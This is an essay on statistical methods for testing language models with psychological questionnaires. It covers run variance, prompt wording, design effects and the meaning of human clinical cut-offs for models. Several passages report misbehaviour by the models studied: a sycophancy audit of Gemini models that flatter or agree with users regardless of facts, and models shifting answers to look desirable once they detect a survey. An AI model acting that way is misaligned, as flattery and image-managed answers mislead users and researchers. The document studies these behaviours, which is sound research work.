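Answers that barely varied between runs sometimes changed with the order of the options. On a question about its politics, the model chose the strongly conservative option in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order, it chose the strongly liberal option in 99.3%. Both times, it nearly always chose the last option. Six of the nine "correct answers" stayed the same after the reversal. One of these, about pushing a man in front of a trolley, also stayed the same when the researchers assigned the model random demographic characteristics.

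### Is low variation a flaw?

Low variation doesn't necessarily make the data faulty, since it may be a real property of the model. If GPT-4-Turbo always rejects statements about enjoying cruelty, a standard deviation of zero describes it correctly. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for models, treats small standard deviations across repeated answers as a sign of stability, which users might well want.

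Trying to make the answers more varied would also be a mistake, and it might not work. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" with "even" or "only" added. In 20 runs of each prompt at temperature 1, the model gave every sentence with "only" the highest rating, 5, while people averaged 4.31. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, the model's answers stayed highly stable at temperatures up to 2.

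A model's scores may barely vary between runs, even at a higher temperature, if it gives one answer nearly all the probability. Suppose it gives "5" a probability of 99.99% at temperature 1 and "4" the rest. By the softmax formula, doubling the temperature lowers the probability of "5" only to about 99%. Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation between runs is noise around one judgment, while variation between people reflects real differences in how they interpret a sentence.

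The reply is right about the data, but it doesn't justify treating the standard deviation across runs as if it were the spread among people. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) counted 190 runs of each prompt as 190 participants and got test statistics far larger than those in the original human study. It then switched to a rank-based test, which doesn't solve the problem. Given the reversal of GPT-3.5's politics, stability across runs of one prompt is also weak evidence of stability across prompts.

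Newer models also show little variation. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers to each of its fictional scenarios and found that instruction-tuned models varied less than people.

### What to report instead

As with PsychoBench, the gap in human SDs should come first, with the run SD reported separately as a measure of consistency. A percentile is easier to understand, but where possible it should come from counting actual human scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 1.00 in the surgery study is 0.9 human SDs below the human average, which would be the 18th percentile if human scores followed a bell curve. But 28% of people gave the same answer as the model, the lowest possible rating on all four items.

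Full distributions can show differences that averages hide. In the surgery study, a t-test found that GPT-4o rated the fictional person significantly lower than people did (p < 0.001), but a rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.49). GPT-4o had the lower average but the higher median (2.00 against 1.75), because a minority of people gave generous ratings that raised the human average. A chart of the scores would make this obvious. The paper attributes the disagreement between the tests to GPT-4o's small SD, but that can't be the main reason, because t would still be about 3.4 if GPT-4o's ratings had varied as much as people's.

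A model's answers can match human reliability statistics without being distributed like people's answers. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used models to simulate people answering two questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a scale go together, was within 0.02 of the human values. But the models chose the lowest option only about 1.3% of the time, less than a tenth as often as people, even when the researchers gave them relevant personal backgrounds.

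Researchers can support the claim that a model scores about the same as people with an equivalence test, but not with a non-significant t-test, which may just reflect too little data. In an equivalence test, they first state a margin, the largest gap that would still count as unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out larger gaps in both directions. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers using simulated participants set the smallest effect of interest in advance and reject any model whose estimated bias is at least that large.

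GPT-4-Turbo's emotionality score, for example, was 0.09 points below the human average. A margin of half a human SD, the range that IPIP suggests calling average, would be 0.33 points.

- standard error = √(0.12²/401 + 0.66²/365) = 0.0351
- test against a gap of −0.33: t = (−0.09 + 0.33) / 0.0351 = 6.8
- test against a gap of +0.33: t = (−0.09 − 0.33) / 0.0351 = −12.0

Both results are significant at the 0.001 level, so the model's average is within half a human SD of the human average. It also differs significantly from the human average, as Peereboom and colleagues found. These findings are consistent because the difference is real but smaller than the half-SD margin.

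Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results because it can decide the outcome. With a stricter margin of 0.2 human SDs (0.13 points), the first test gives t = 1.2 and p = 0.12, which doesn't establish equivalence.

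## How many independent observations a set of model answers contains

The tests in the earlier sections, including the equivalence test for GPT-4-Turbo, mostly count each run as one independent observation. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, checked this kind of assumption in an audit of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The audit gave 350 prompts to eight of Google's Gemini models under three sets of instructions, producing 8,830 responses. The main judge, which scored responses from 1 to 5, was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight models tested. Keough estimated that the responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The same problem arises when a researcher compares repeated runs with a human norm, although the audit did not include one.

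### From 8,830 responses to 1,716

Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If a demand for praise gets flattery out of one model, it will probably get some out of the next. Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster and measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

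The intraclass correlation is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if those to the same prompt are identical. Keough's value is 0.171, so about 17% of the variance in sycophancy scores lies between prompts.

To see how this affects an average, take m responses to one prompt, each with variance v. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρv. Dividing by m² gives

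variance of the mean = (v/m) × [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Independent responses would give v/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Keough's data have 8,830 / 350 = 25.2 responses per prompt, so

- design effect = 1 + 0.171 × 24.2 = 5.14
- effective sample size = 8,830 / 5.14 ≈ 1,717

The paper's figures, 5.15 and 1,716, differ only because of rounding. Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so Keough warns that the published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

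Collecting more responses to the same prompts would help very little. As m grows, the responses to one prompt approach the value of 1/ρ independent responses, or 5.8 here. At this level of correlation, 350 prompts can never be worth more than about 2,050 independent responses. (This limit and the other recalculations below are not in the papers and use rounded figures.)

The main findings held when Keough counted 350 prompts instead of 8,830 responses. Gemini 2.5 models averaged 1.83 for sycophancy, compared with 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. With a Friedman test, which ranks the three generations within each prompt, the test statistic fell only from 294 to 243, and the p-value was still far below 0.001.

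One reason for the small drop is that all three generations answered the same prompts. A prompt that invites flattery raises all three averages, so much of its effect cancels out when one generation's average is subtracted from another's. The design effect of 5.15 applies to the overall average and can overstate the problem for comparisons between models. The prompts' effects don't cancel out in a comparison with a human norm, because the people in the normative sample never saw the prompts.

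Even 1,716 may overstate the number of independent observations. A language model wrote most of the 350 prompts from ten examples per category, so the prompts may resemble each other more than prompts from 350 different users would.

### Pseudoreplication

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this kind of error pseudoreplication in 1984. It means counting related measurements of one thing as if they came from independent things. Suppose a researcher fertilises one field, leaves another alone and measures 500 plants in each. The averages will be precise, but the fields may also differ in soil or sunlight. Measuring more plants wouldn't solve this, because the experiment would still have only one fertilised field. In research on language models, the answers correspond to the plants, and the field may be a prompt, a question or a model.

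The error is largest when a model's answers hardly vary between repeats of the same question. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models to choose between two defensible actions in each of 225 short scenarios for *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. Most models answered every scenario 30 times at temperature 0. The median intraclass correlation was 0.985, which makes the design effect about 1 + 0.985 × 29 = 29.6. Thirty answers to a scenario therefore count as roughly one independent answer. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but the effective sample sizes were 214 to 296.

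Didenko and colleagues therefore averaged the repeated answers first and counted each scenario as one observation. Counting every answer would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Their intervals show how much the results might change with a new set of scenarios. They acknowledge that the intervals don't cover changes in the prompt, because they used only one template.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

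Ignoring the choice of wording is related to a mistake psychologists call the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment that Herbert Clark used in 1973. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. A researcher picks some of each, happens to pick easier nouns, and tests enough participants to find a significant difference. The result would replicate with new participants given the same words, but a second researcher using different words could find the opposite just as reliably.

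Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Both researchers treat their words as fixed, as if no other words could have been in the experiment, yet draw conclusions about all nouns and verbs. Their tests account for the random choice of participants but not of words.

Ball and colleagues showed that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can shift a model's accuracy by much more than the usual margin of error. They gave GPT-4 random lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how often "mango" appeared. With 15-word lists, it was right in 61.2% of 500 trials when the question came before the list and in 88.6% when the list came first. That is a difference of 27 percentage points, while the usual margin of error for the first figure is about 4. Replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" gave 53.6%.

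The margin of 4 points is correct for new lists with the same wording and the same two words, but not for GPT-4's ability to count in general. Ball and colleagues conclude that the ordinary formula gives only a lower bound on the uncertainty, and they couldn't rule out a margin as large as 30 points.

Counting fruit is very different from answering a personality questionnaire, and wording may have a smaller effect on the questionnaire. But different instructions may partly explain why one study put GPT-4's Machiavellianism above the human average and another put it below.

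### Wordings and runs in one formula

Runs in fresh contexts are independent of each other only for a fixed model, prompt and settings, so they can't be counted as independent people. Similarly, a thousand tosses of one coin give a precise estimate of that coin's bias but no information about other coins.

To include the choice of prompt, suppose a researcher writes P wordings of the instructions and does R runs with each. Each score is then the sum of three parts:

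score = model's average over all such wordings + shift due to the wording + random deviation of the run

Call the standard deviation of the wording shifts the prompt SD. Averaging R runs of one wording divides the run variance by R but leaves that wording's shift untouched, since all R runs share it. The average for one wording therefore has variance

prompt SD² + run SD² / R

Averaging over P independently chosen wordings divides all of this by P:

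variance of the model's mean = prompt SD² / P + run SD² / (P × R)

Extra runs shrink only the second term. For example, an invented model might have a prompt SD of 0.3 and a run SD of 0.2 on a five-point scale. The "naive" standard error in the table treats every run as independent.

| Wordings × runs each | Total runs | True standard error | Naive standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.006 |
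| 1 × 100 | 100 | 0.301 | 0.020 |
| 5 × 20 | 100 | 0.136 | 0.034 |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

With one wording, increasing the runs from 100 to 1,000 lowers the naive standard error from 0.020 to 0.006, but the true standard error stays at about 0.30. Spreading 100 runs across twenty wordings, with five runs each, lowers the true standard error to 0.07. The intraclass correlation in this example is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.69, so even an unlimited number of runs with one wording is equivalent to only 1 / 0.69 = 1.4 independent answers.

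Variation between prompt wordings also affects comparisons with a human norm. Suppose a model, tested 1,000 times with one wording, scores 0.3 above the average of PsychoBench's Big Five norm (1,221 people, SD 0.9). Welch's test gives t = 11. Including the prompt variance in the standard error reduces t to 1.0, and more runs with the same wording would barely raise it. If twenty wordings with five runs each gave the same gap, t would be about 4.

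PsychoBench's own ten runs varied the order of the questions but not the instructions, so they correspond to one wording in the table.

For a fixed total number of runs, using each wording only once is always best. But good paraphrases take effort to write. If a new wording takes as much effort as 100 extra runs, the most efficient number of runs per wording in this example is √(100 × 0.2² / 0.3²), or about 7. Estimating the prompt SD and the run SD separately also requires at least two runs per wording.

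Didenko and colleagues cite similar results from real data. In an analysis by Žatuchin, increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a coefficient measuring how well scores generalise only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Lowering the temperature can make an estimate less precise. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, at temperature 0 it will always answer "yes" under the first and never under the second. The SD across runs falls to zero, but the difference between wordings grows from 20 percentage points to 100. Didenko and colleagues mention an example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the variance of an estimate.

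Some questions do require many runs of one prompt. A company whose chatbot always uses the same instructions may only want to know how the model behaves under them, and then the naive standard error of 0.006 is the right one. Many runs are also the only way to find out how often a model gives a rare answer, such as GPT-4's score of 53 on the depression questionnaire. The formula matters when a researcher wants to draw conclusions about the model in general.

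### What a stable average leaves out

Some studies choose the number of runs by checking when the results stabilize. *Expressing Social Emotions* asked models to rate how strongly people from the United States, Mexico and Chile would express various emotions. It used 190 runs per prompt, a number chosen after what it calls a statistical stability analysis.

Averaging 190 runs of the same prompt is a reasonable way to deal with run noise. If the run SD is one point, the standard error is 0.07, so more runs will barely change the average for that prompt. But a different prompt can have a different average, however many times each prompt is run.

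The study's other experiments prompted the Mexican and Chilean personas first in Spanish and then in English. Switching to English raised all six models' scores for agreement with the human results. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2 to 6 on a scale from −9 to 9. Changing the language may have a larger effect than rewording a prompt, but the stability of the 190 runs in Spanish did not show how the scores would change in English.

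Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests a similar rule for repeated runs. Researchers could, for example, continue until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. With the run SD of 0.2 in the example above, they would stop after about seven runs. The prompt SD of 0.3 would still leave the model's general average uncertain by about 0.6 points in either direction. Lin's workflow tests paraphrases of the prompt in a separate step to address this.

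### Choosing what to count

Lin's workflow, a tutorial with no data of its own, distinguishes three units that researchers easily confuse. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher independently samples or manipulates. The unit of analysis is the level at which the study draws its conclusion. If a researcher queries each of several models 20 times and averages the answers to compare the models, the unit of observation is the response and the unit of analysis is the model.

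The experimental unit is the run when a study measures how consistent one prompt's results are, the prompt when it tests wording, and the model when it compares models. Lin repeats Miller's warning that naive standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more.

Researchers often start by averaging repeated runs, but the averages may still be related. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system prompt made six models' advice on quitting smoking more consistent. Twelve fictional users, such as a 16-year-old student and a 68-year-old retired pharmacist, each asked the same four questions. The researchers ran every combination five times with the system prompt and five times without it, producing 2,880 responses. They averaged the five repeats, which left 48 pairs of averages per model, one for each user and question, and ran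 paired t-tests on those. Of 24 tests on four measures, 21 were significant at the 0.05 level.

This is much better than counting 240 separate responses per condition, but the 48 averages still share twelve users and four questions. One measure was how many of seven basic facts a response included. The published averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro imply these changes:

| Question | Change in number of facts |
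| --- | --- |
| How to quit smoking | +0.75 |
| How to quit with gummies | +1.43 |
| How to quit with a necklace | +1.90 |
| How to quit while pregnant | −1.00 |

The average change is +0.77. With 48 observations, t is 4.1 and p is about 0.0002. If each question counts as one observation, t is 1.2 and p is 0.31.

The drop on the pregnancy question was partly intended, because the system prompt told models not to recommend medication to pregnant users. Yousefi and colleagues therefore leave that question out of their main comparison of facts, but they include it in their t-tests. The test with 48 observations is defensible as a description of these four questions, though the average of +0.77 includes one change in the opposite direction. Four questions are too few to draw conclusions about questions on quitting smoking in general.

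Other effects in the study are large enough to detect with few independent observations. The system prompt shortened Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses by 525 words on average. Even if all the variation in that change were between questions, a test with four observations would still give a t statistic of about 8.

In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) measured how often a standard test goes wrong when wordings vary. They studied market research in which a language model plays many different shoppers, each of whom reads a customer's message about wanting sneakers or boots and says whether they would be interested too. The standard approach treats each shopper as an independent respondent.

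To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message into two groups and compared the groups. They used a sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each group and should report a significant difference about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, it did so between 31% and 72% of the time for nine of the ten models. The tenth always answered "yes". A wording that appeals to one simulated shopper tends to appeal to others, so the answers of 50 shoppers are not 50 independent observations. The error rates were lower with ten shoppers, so adding respondents made the test less reliable.

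Their alternative counts each pair of wordings as one observation. For each pair, it averages the difference between the two messages over all shoppers, and it averages the results across pairs. The test then repeatedly flips the signs of the pairs' differences at random and recalculates the overall average. The p-value is the share of these recalculated averages that are at least as far from zero as the original. With 50 shoppers, the test's false positive rate was between 2% and 8%.

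The same study confirms that more wordings help more than more repeats. These are the shares of samples in which the new test detected a difference between sneakers and boots, using the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model and 50 shoppers:

| Wordings | Repeats per wording | Difference detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 49% |
| 5 | 20 | 49% |
| 20 | 5 | 100% |

Quadrupling the repeats did nothing, while quadrupling the wordings made detection certain in these samples.

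With five wordings, a test that goes through every pattern of signs cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, a limit that the paper understates. Five differences have only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and the real pattern and its mirror image always count as extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. The 49% for five wordings presumably arises because the paper's test draws patterns at random, which can make the estimated p-value slightly too low. At least six wordings are needed for the 0.05 level and eight for the 0.01 level.

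A researcher could adapt this test to a human norm by subtracting the human mean from each wording's average and flipping the signs of those differences. This treats the human mean as exact, which is reasonable with a large normative sample, and assumes the wording shifts are roughly symmetrical.

### Four repairs and when they fail

The simplest repair is **averaging** the runs for each wording and running an ordinary t-test on the means. With five wordings and 20 runs each, the example above has a standard error of 0.136, and the multiplier for five observations is 2.776, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.38 points either way. The interval is wide because five wordings provide little information. Lin points out that when all clusters are the same size, averaging gives the same answer as more complicated models.

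Averaging fails at the wrong level, as the smoking study shows. It also works less well when wordings have very different numbers of usable runs, because a mean of two runs counts as much as a mean of fifty. Averaging also hides how the scores are distributed, as with GPT-4's lopsided neuroticism scores in PsychoBench.

**Mixed models** keep every response and estimate the variance from each source separately. They can handle wordings and questionnaire items at the same time, which averaging can't do easily. When language models are the clusters, Lin suggests using at least 20 to get stable estimates of the variance between them. These methods also work poorly when answers barely vary, since there is little or no variance to divide up.

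A mixed model accounts only for the sources of variation the researcher includes. Lin's worked example tests whether reading a story about individualism or collectivism changes how a language model describes itself, and the analysis includes terms for sessions and questionnaire items. If each condition uses only one story, more sessions will give a more precise estimate of the difference between those two stories. But, as with Clark's problem, more sessions can't show that other stories about individualism would have the same effect.

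**Cluster-robust standard errors** use the variation between clusters to correct the uncertainty of the estimated average, without changing the average itself. They are useful when a researcher has many clusters and doesn't need to separate the sources of variance. With few clusters, they tend to be too small. Lin sets the threshold for this problem at about 20 clusters, while Didenko and colleagues cite a stricter standard of about 50. They warn that for panels of 11 to 20 models, like their own, tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

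The number of clusters can also be smaller than the number of models. Two of the twenty models in their panel, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical results on all 214 scenarios that both answered, so the panel effectively contains nineteen models. These standard errors can be corrected for small numbers of clusters, but Lin considers results from fewer than five models essentially descriptive whatever the method.

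**The cluster bootstrap** draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these averages estimates the standard error. Drawing individual runs instead would break up the clusters and again treat the runs as independent.

With few clusters, the bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow. For five wordings, its standard error is on average about √(4/5) = 0.89 times the correct size, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. In the example, the interval would extend only about 0.24 points either way instead of 0.38. Lin recommends the cluster bootstrap as a check on other methods, not as the standard solution when there are few clusters.

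None of the four methods can make up for having only one wording, because the prompt SD is estimated from differences between wordings. A researcher with such data can still report a precise average for that prompt, or borrow a prompt SD from another study and say so. Collecting more wordings is better, but they need to vary as much as the prompts other researchers might reasonably have written. Twenty near-identical paraphrases would give too small an estimate of the prompt SD.

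## Health screening questionnaires and the meaning of a human cut-off for a model

Sampling more wordings gives a better estimate of a model's average score, but the score still needs interpreting, which is especially hard with health screening questionnaires. These ask about sleep, worry and alcohol, and have cut-offs for deciding which people need further assessment. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) found that four models scored above the cut-offs for anxiety and depression when given the questions one at a time, but most scored below them when given the whole questionnaire.

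### The same questions, one at a time and together

In April 2025, O'Malley tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1, all since superseded. The questionnaires were the GAD-7 for anxiety, the PHQ-9 for depression, the AUDIT for hazardous drinking and the FANTASTIC lifestyle assessment. O'Malley prompted each model to imagine being a random member of the public.

In the "naive" condition, each question went into a separate call, so the model could not see which questionnaire it came from. In the "informed" condition, all the questions appeared together. O'Malley collected 100 completed runs per model, questionnaire and condition, replacing any refusals. The table gives the average naive score, then the average informed score.

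| Respondent | GAD-7 (0–21) | PHQ-9 (0–27) | AUDIT (0–40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 → 7.7 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 2.5 → 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 → 7.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 2.7 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 → 8.5 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 |
| o1 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 11.7 → 7.2 |
| General population | about 3 | about 3 | 3.8 |
| Usual cut-off | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| *Random answers* | 10.5 | 13.5 | 20 |

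(The random-answer row and the recalculations below are not in the papers and use rounded figures.)

In the naive condition, all eight averages for anxiety and depression were above the cut-off of 10, but only o1's two stayed above it in the informed condition. On the lifestyle assessment, where higher is healthier, the models' scores rose from 60–64 to 71–75 out of 100, close to the human average of 73.9. The answers became significantly healthier in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were on the AUDIT, where GPT-4o barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking.

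O'Malley favors social desirability bias as the explanation, meaning the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. But on the PHQ-9, the naive averages of GPT-4o and o1 were 13.50 and 13.52, almost exactly the 13.5 expected from random answers. The models weren't answering at random, because their totals had a standard deviation of only about 1.4, compared with 3.4 for random answers. A habit of choosing the two middle options would fit these results better.

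O'Malley considers this possibility and correctly points out that the AUDIT scores don't fit it. But the paper wrongly places the o1 models "well above the midpoint" of the AUDIT. Their naive scores are 12 to 13, and the midpoint is 20.

### What a cut-off tells a doctor

A clinical cut-off is a score that researchers have checked against diagnoses. They give people the questionnaire, interview them separately to establish who has the condition, and calculate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who score at or above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of people without it who score below. According to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, a meta-analysis of 44,503 people found that a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 gave the best combination of the two, at 85% each.

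Even so, many people who score above the cut-off don't have depression. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have it. Of those, 85 will score 10 or more, but so will 135 of the other 900, so only 85 of the 220 positive results (39%) are correct. If half the group had depression, 85% would be correct. In general,

share of positives that are correct = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

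Sensitivity and specificity also vary between populations. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* reports that a cut-off of 10 detected only 69% of people with depression among primary care patients in Botswana. In *Validation of screening tools for common mental health disorders*, a study of methadone patients in Hanoi, the chosen cut-off was 5, at which 58% of positive results were correct. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* covers 100 studies, whose best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18.

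For language models, nobody can supply the formula's values for sensitivity, specificity or prevalence (the share of models with depression). Estimating sensitivity would require a group of models known to be depressed, and estimating specificity would require a group known not to be, both identified by something other than the questionnaire. For a person, the cut-off comes with a probability of having the condition, but a model's score of 13.5 has no such probability attached, even though it is above the cut-off of 10.

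The same is true of severity labels. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* lists PHQ-9 scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. O'Malley describes the naive scores as in the "moderate to severe range". This correctly describes where the scores fall, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding about the models' health.

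### A question about two weeks of sleep

One PHQ-9 item asks how often the respondent has been bothered by trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much, over the past two weeks. If a person answers "nearly every day", that answer is either true or false, and a partner's account or data from a sleep tracker might contradict it.

If a question about trouble sleeping refers to the model itself, "not at all" is literally true, as it is of anything that doesn't sleep. If a model answers every item this way, its total is 0, which in a person would indicate no symptoms.

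The two-week period that the questions ask about is also a problem, because a model answering in a fresh context has no record of it. The same model may have produced answers in millions of conversations during that time, but the run that fills in the questionnaire still has no two weeks of its own to report on.

Other items might be easier to apply to a model. For example, someone could argue that a model has internal states that play a role similar to losing interest in things. A researcher would need evidence from outside the questionnaire that those states exist, and evidence that the model's answers depend on them.

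O'Malley avoids some of this by asking the model about an imaginary member of the public. No single answer can be false, because the person is invented, but 100 answers together can still describe the public poorly. If each run described a different random member of the public, the PHQ-9 scores should average about 3, with an SD of about 3.5.

The naive averages of 13.5 to 17.5 are far too high. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection*, people with major depression averaged 13 and people without it averaged 4, so the models' "random member of the public" scored at least as high as a typical person with depression. The informed scores are closer but still too high. GPT-4o's informed SD of 3.48 is almost identical to the human SD, but its average is more than 4 points above the public's.

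The naive condition also makes the spread of total scores too small. Each question goes into a separate call, so the nine answers describe nine different imaginary people and are uncorrelated. One person's answers tend to be correlated, which widens the spread of totals, as clustering does in the design effect. With an average correlation of 0.4 between items, for example, the variance of the totals is 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2 times what it would be without correlation. Losing the correlation would therefore cut the SD roughly in half, even if the distribution of answers to each item matched the public's.

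### The human SD as a unit

O'Malley compared the two conditions with t-tests but ran no test against the human norms. The GAD-7 norm came from a German sample with an average age of 48, while the prompt specified no age, sex or country. O'Malley adds that 100 runs of one model are not a sample from a comparable population.

The human SD still appears in the paper, but "only as a scaling constant", to compare shifts on questionnaires with different ranges. The difference from an ordinary z-score is easy to see in the formula. If h is the human mean and S the human SD, the shift is

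(naive − h)/S − (informed − h)/S = (naive − informed)/S

The human mean cancels out, so the result gives only the size of a change, not where the model falls among people. GPT-4o mini's shift of 8.2 points on the GAD-7 is 2.4 human SDs, while its shift of 13.5 points on the lifestyle assessment is only 1.4. Cohen's d for the GAD-7 shift is 8.6 because it divides by the SD across runs, which is much smaller than the human SD.

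The size of a shift in SDs still depends on which people the SD comes from. GPT-4o mini's PHQ-9 score fell by 11.9 points when O'Malley changed only whether the questions appeared together. That drop is 3.4 SDs in the general population. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection* gives an SD of 4 for people without depression and 6 for people with it, so the drop would be about 3 SDs for the first group and 2 for the second. It is large by any of these measures, and it exceeds the 9-point difference between the average scores of people with and without major depression.

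### Which presentation to compare with the norm

An earlier study found a similar effect on personality scores. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of different sizes and gave each batch to the model in a fresh context. These are GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

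| Trait | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Shift in human SDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people usually consider desirable, by 1.2 human SDs on average. When the number of questions rose from 1 to 10, the shift was 1.06 SDs for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and only 0.18 for Llama 2.

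When a prompt contained five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers to single questions about as much as showing it five at once, so the length of the prompt can't fully explain the shift.

A growing tendency to agree can't explain the whole shift. The shift was 1.15 SDs when all the items were forward-keyed and 0.54 SDs when all were reverse-keyed. If a tendency to agree raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount, averaging them removes its effect and leaves a shift of about 0.85 SDs.

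GPT-4's single-question scores are fairly close to the midpoint of 3, just as the naive PHQ-9 scores were close to the midpoint of 13.5. GPT-4 may therefore give noncommittal answers to isolated questions and take on the role of a survey respondent once it detects a survey. If so, the single-question scores should not be treated as undistorted answers that the longer prompts then distort.

In people, social desirability bias is a gap between the answer and the truth. If someone understates their weight, weighing them can reveal it. There is no equivalent check for GPT-4's conscientiousness, so the data show that presentation affects the score but not which score is biased.

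Showing a model the whole questionnaire is better for comparing its answers with a human norm. People in a normative sample normally see all the items and can tell roughly what the test is about, so the human average already reflects any wish to look good. A model that sees one item at a time is taking a different test. However, the whole questionnaire is not a more truthful measure of the model, and neither presentation resembles how people use a chatbot if they never give it questionnaires.

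Researchers should ideally report both how far a model's score is from the human average and how much the score changes when the questions are presented differently. In PsychoBench, which listed all the questions in one prompt, GPT-4's extraversion was 0.33 human SDs above the human average. In Salecha and colleagues' study, changing the number of questions per prompt shifted GPT-4's extraversion by 0.89 human SDs. The two studies used different questionnaires, but the 0.33 SD gap could plausibly disappear or reverse if the questions were presented differently.

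### Human thresholds in three other studies

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-4's scores on the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which has 20 statements such as "I am tense" and a total score between 20 and 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 over five runs at temperature 0 with shuffled answer options. When a first-person account of a traumatic event came before each statement, the average rose to 67.8. Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered it to 44.4.

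Ben-Zion and colleagues interpret these scores with human bands, in which 20–37 is no or low anxiety, 38–44 is moderate and 45–80 is high. They took the bands from a study of patients receiving injections in the eye. *Impact of COVID-19 on Mental Health of Chinese Residents* uses different bands, in which 21–39 is mild, 40–59 is moderate and 60–80 is severe.

The choice of cut-offs can change how the relaxation result is classified. The reported score of 44.4 falls between "moderate" and "high" in the first set. But the 25 scores in the paper's table average 45.3, because the average given for one exercise doesn't match its five scores. A score of 45.3 is "high" in the first set, while both averages are "moderate" in the second. Random answers would average 50, which is also "high" in the first set.

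The 37-point rise after the traumatic accounts is so large that it is clear wherever the cut-offs between bands are set. A neutral text about legislatures raised the score less than any of the traumatic accounts did, so the rise depended partly on what the text was about. It is less clear whose anxiety GPT-4 was rating, since "I am tense" is a fair description of the narrator in a 300-word first-person account by someone who has just survived an ambush. Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" metaphorical, but they also conclude that emotional text negatively affects GPT-4.

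In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. After a series of therapy questions, the models completed more than twenty questionnaires. The abstract of the December 2025 version reports that all three met or exceeded human thresholds for several overlapping syndromes, but the main text calls such use of cut-offs "an interpretive metaphor, not a literal diagnosis". The Decoder reported the threshold finding to a wider audience in *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*.

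The way the items were presented again made a large difference to the scores. In its extended-thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 80 out of 80 on a worry questionnaire when it was given one item at a time, and 16, the lowest possible score, when it was given them all at once. The paper's thresholds are also inconsistent. Gemini's score of 15 on the GAD-7 in one set-up counts as severe under the bands in the text but moderate under those in the results table.

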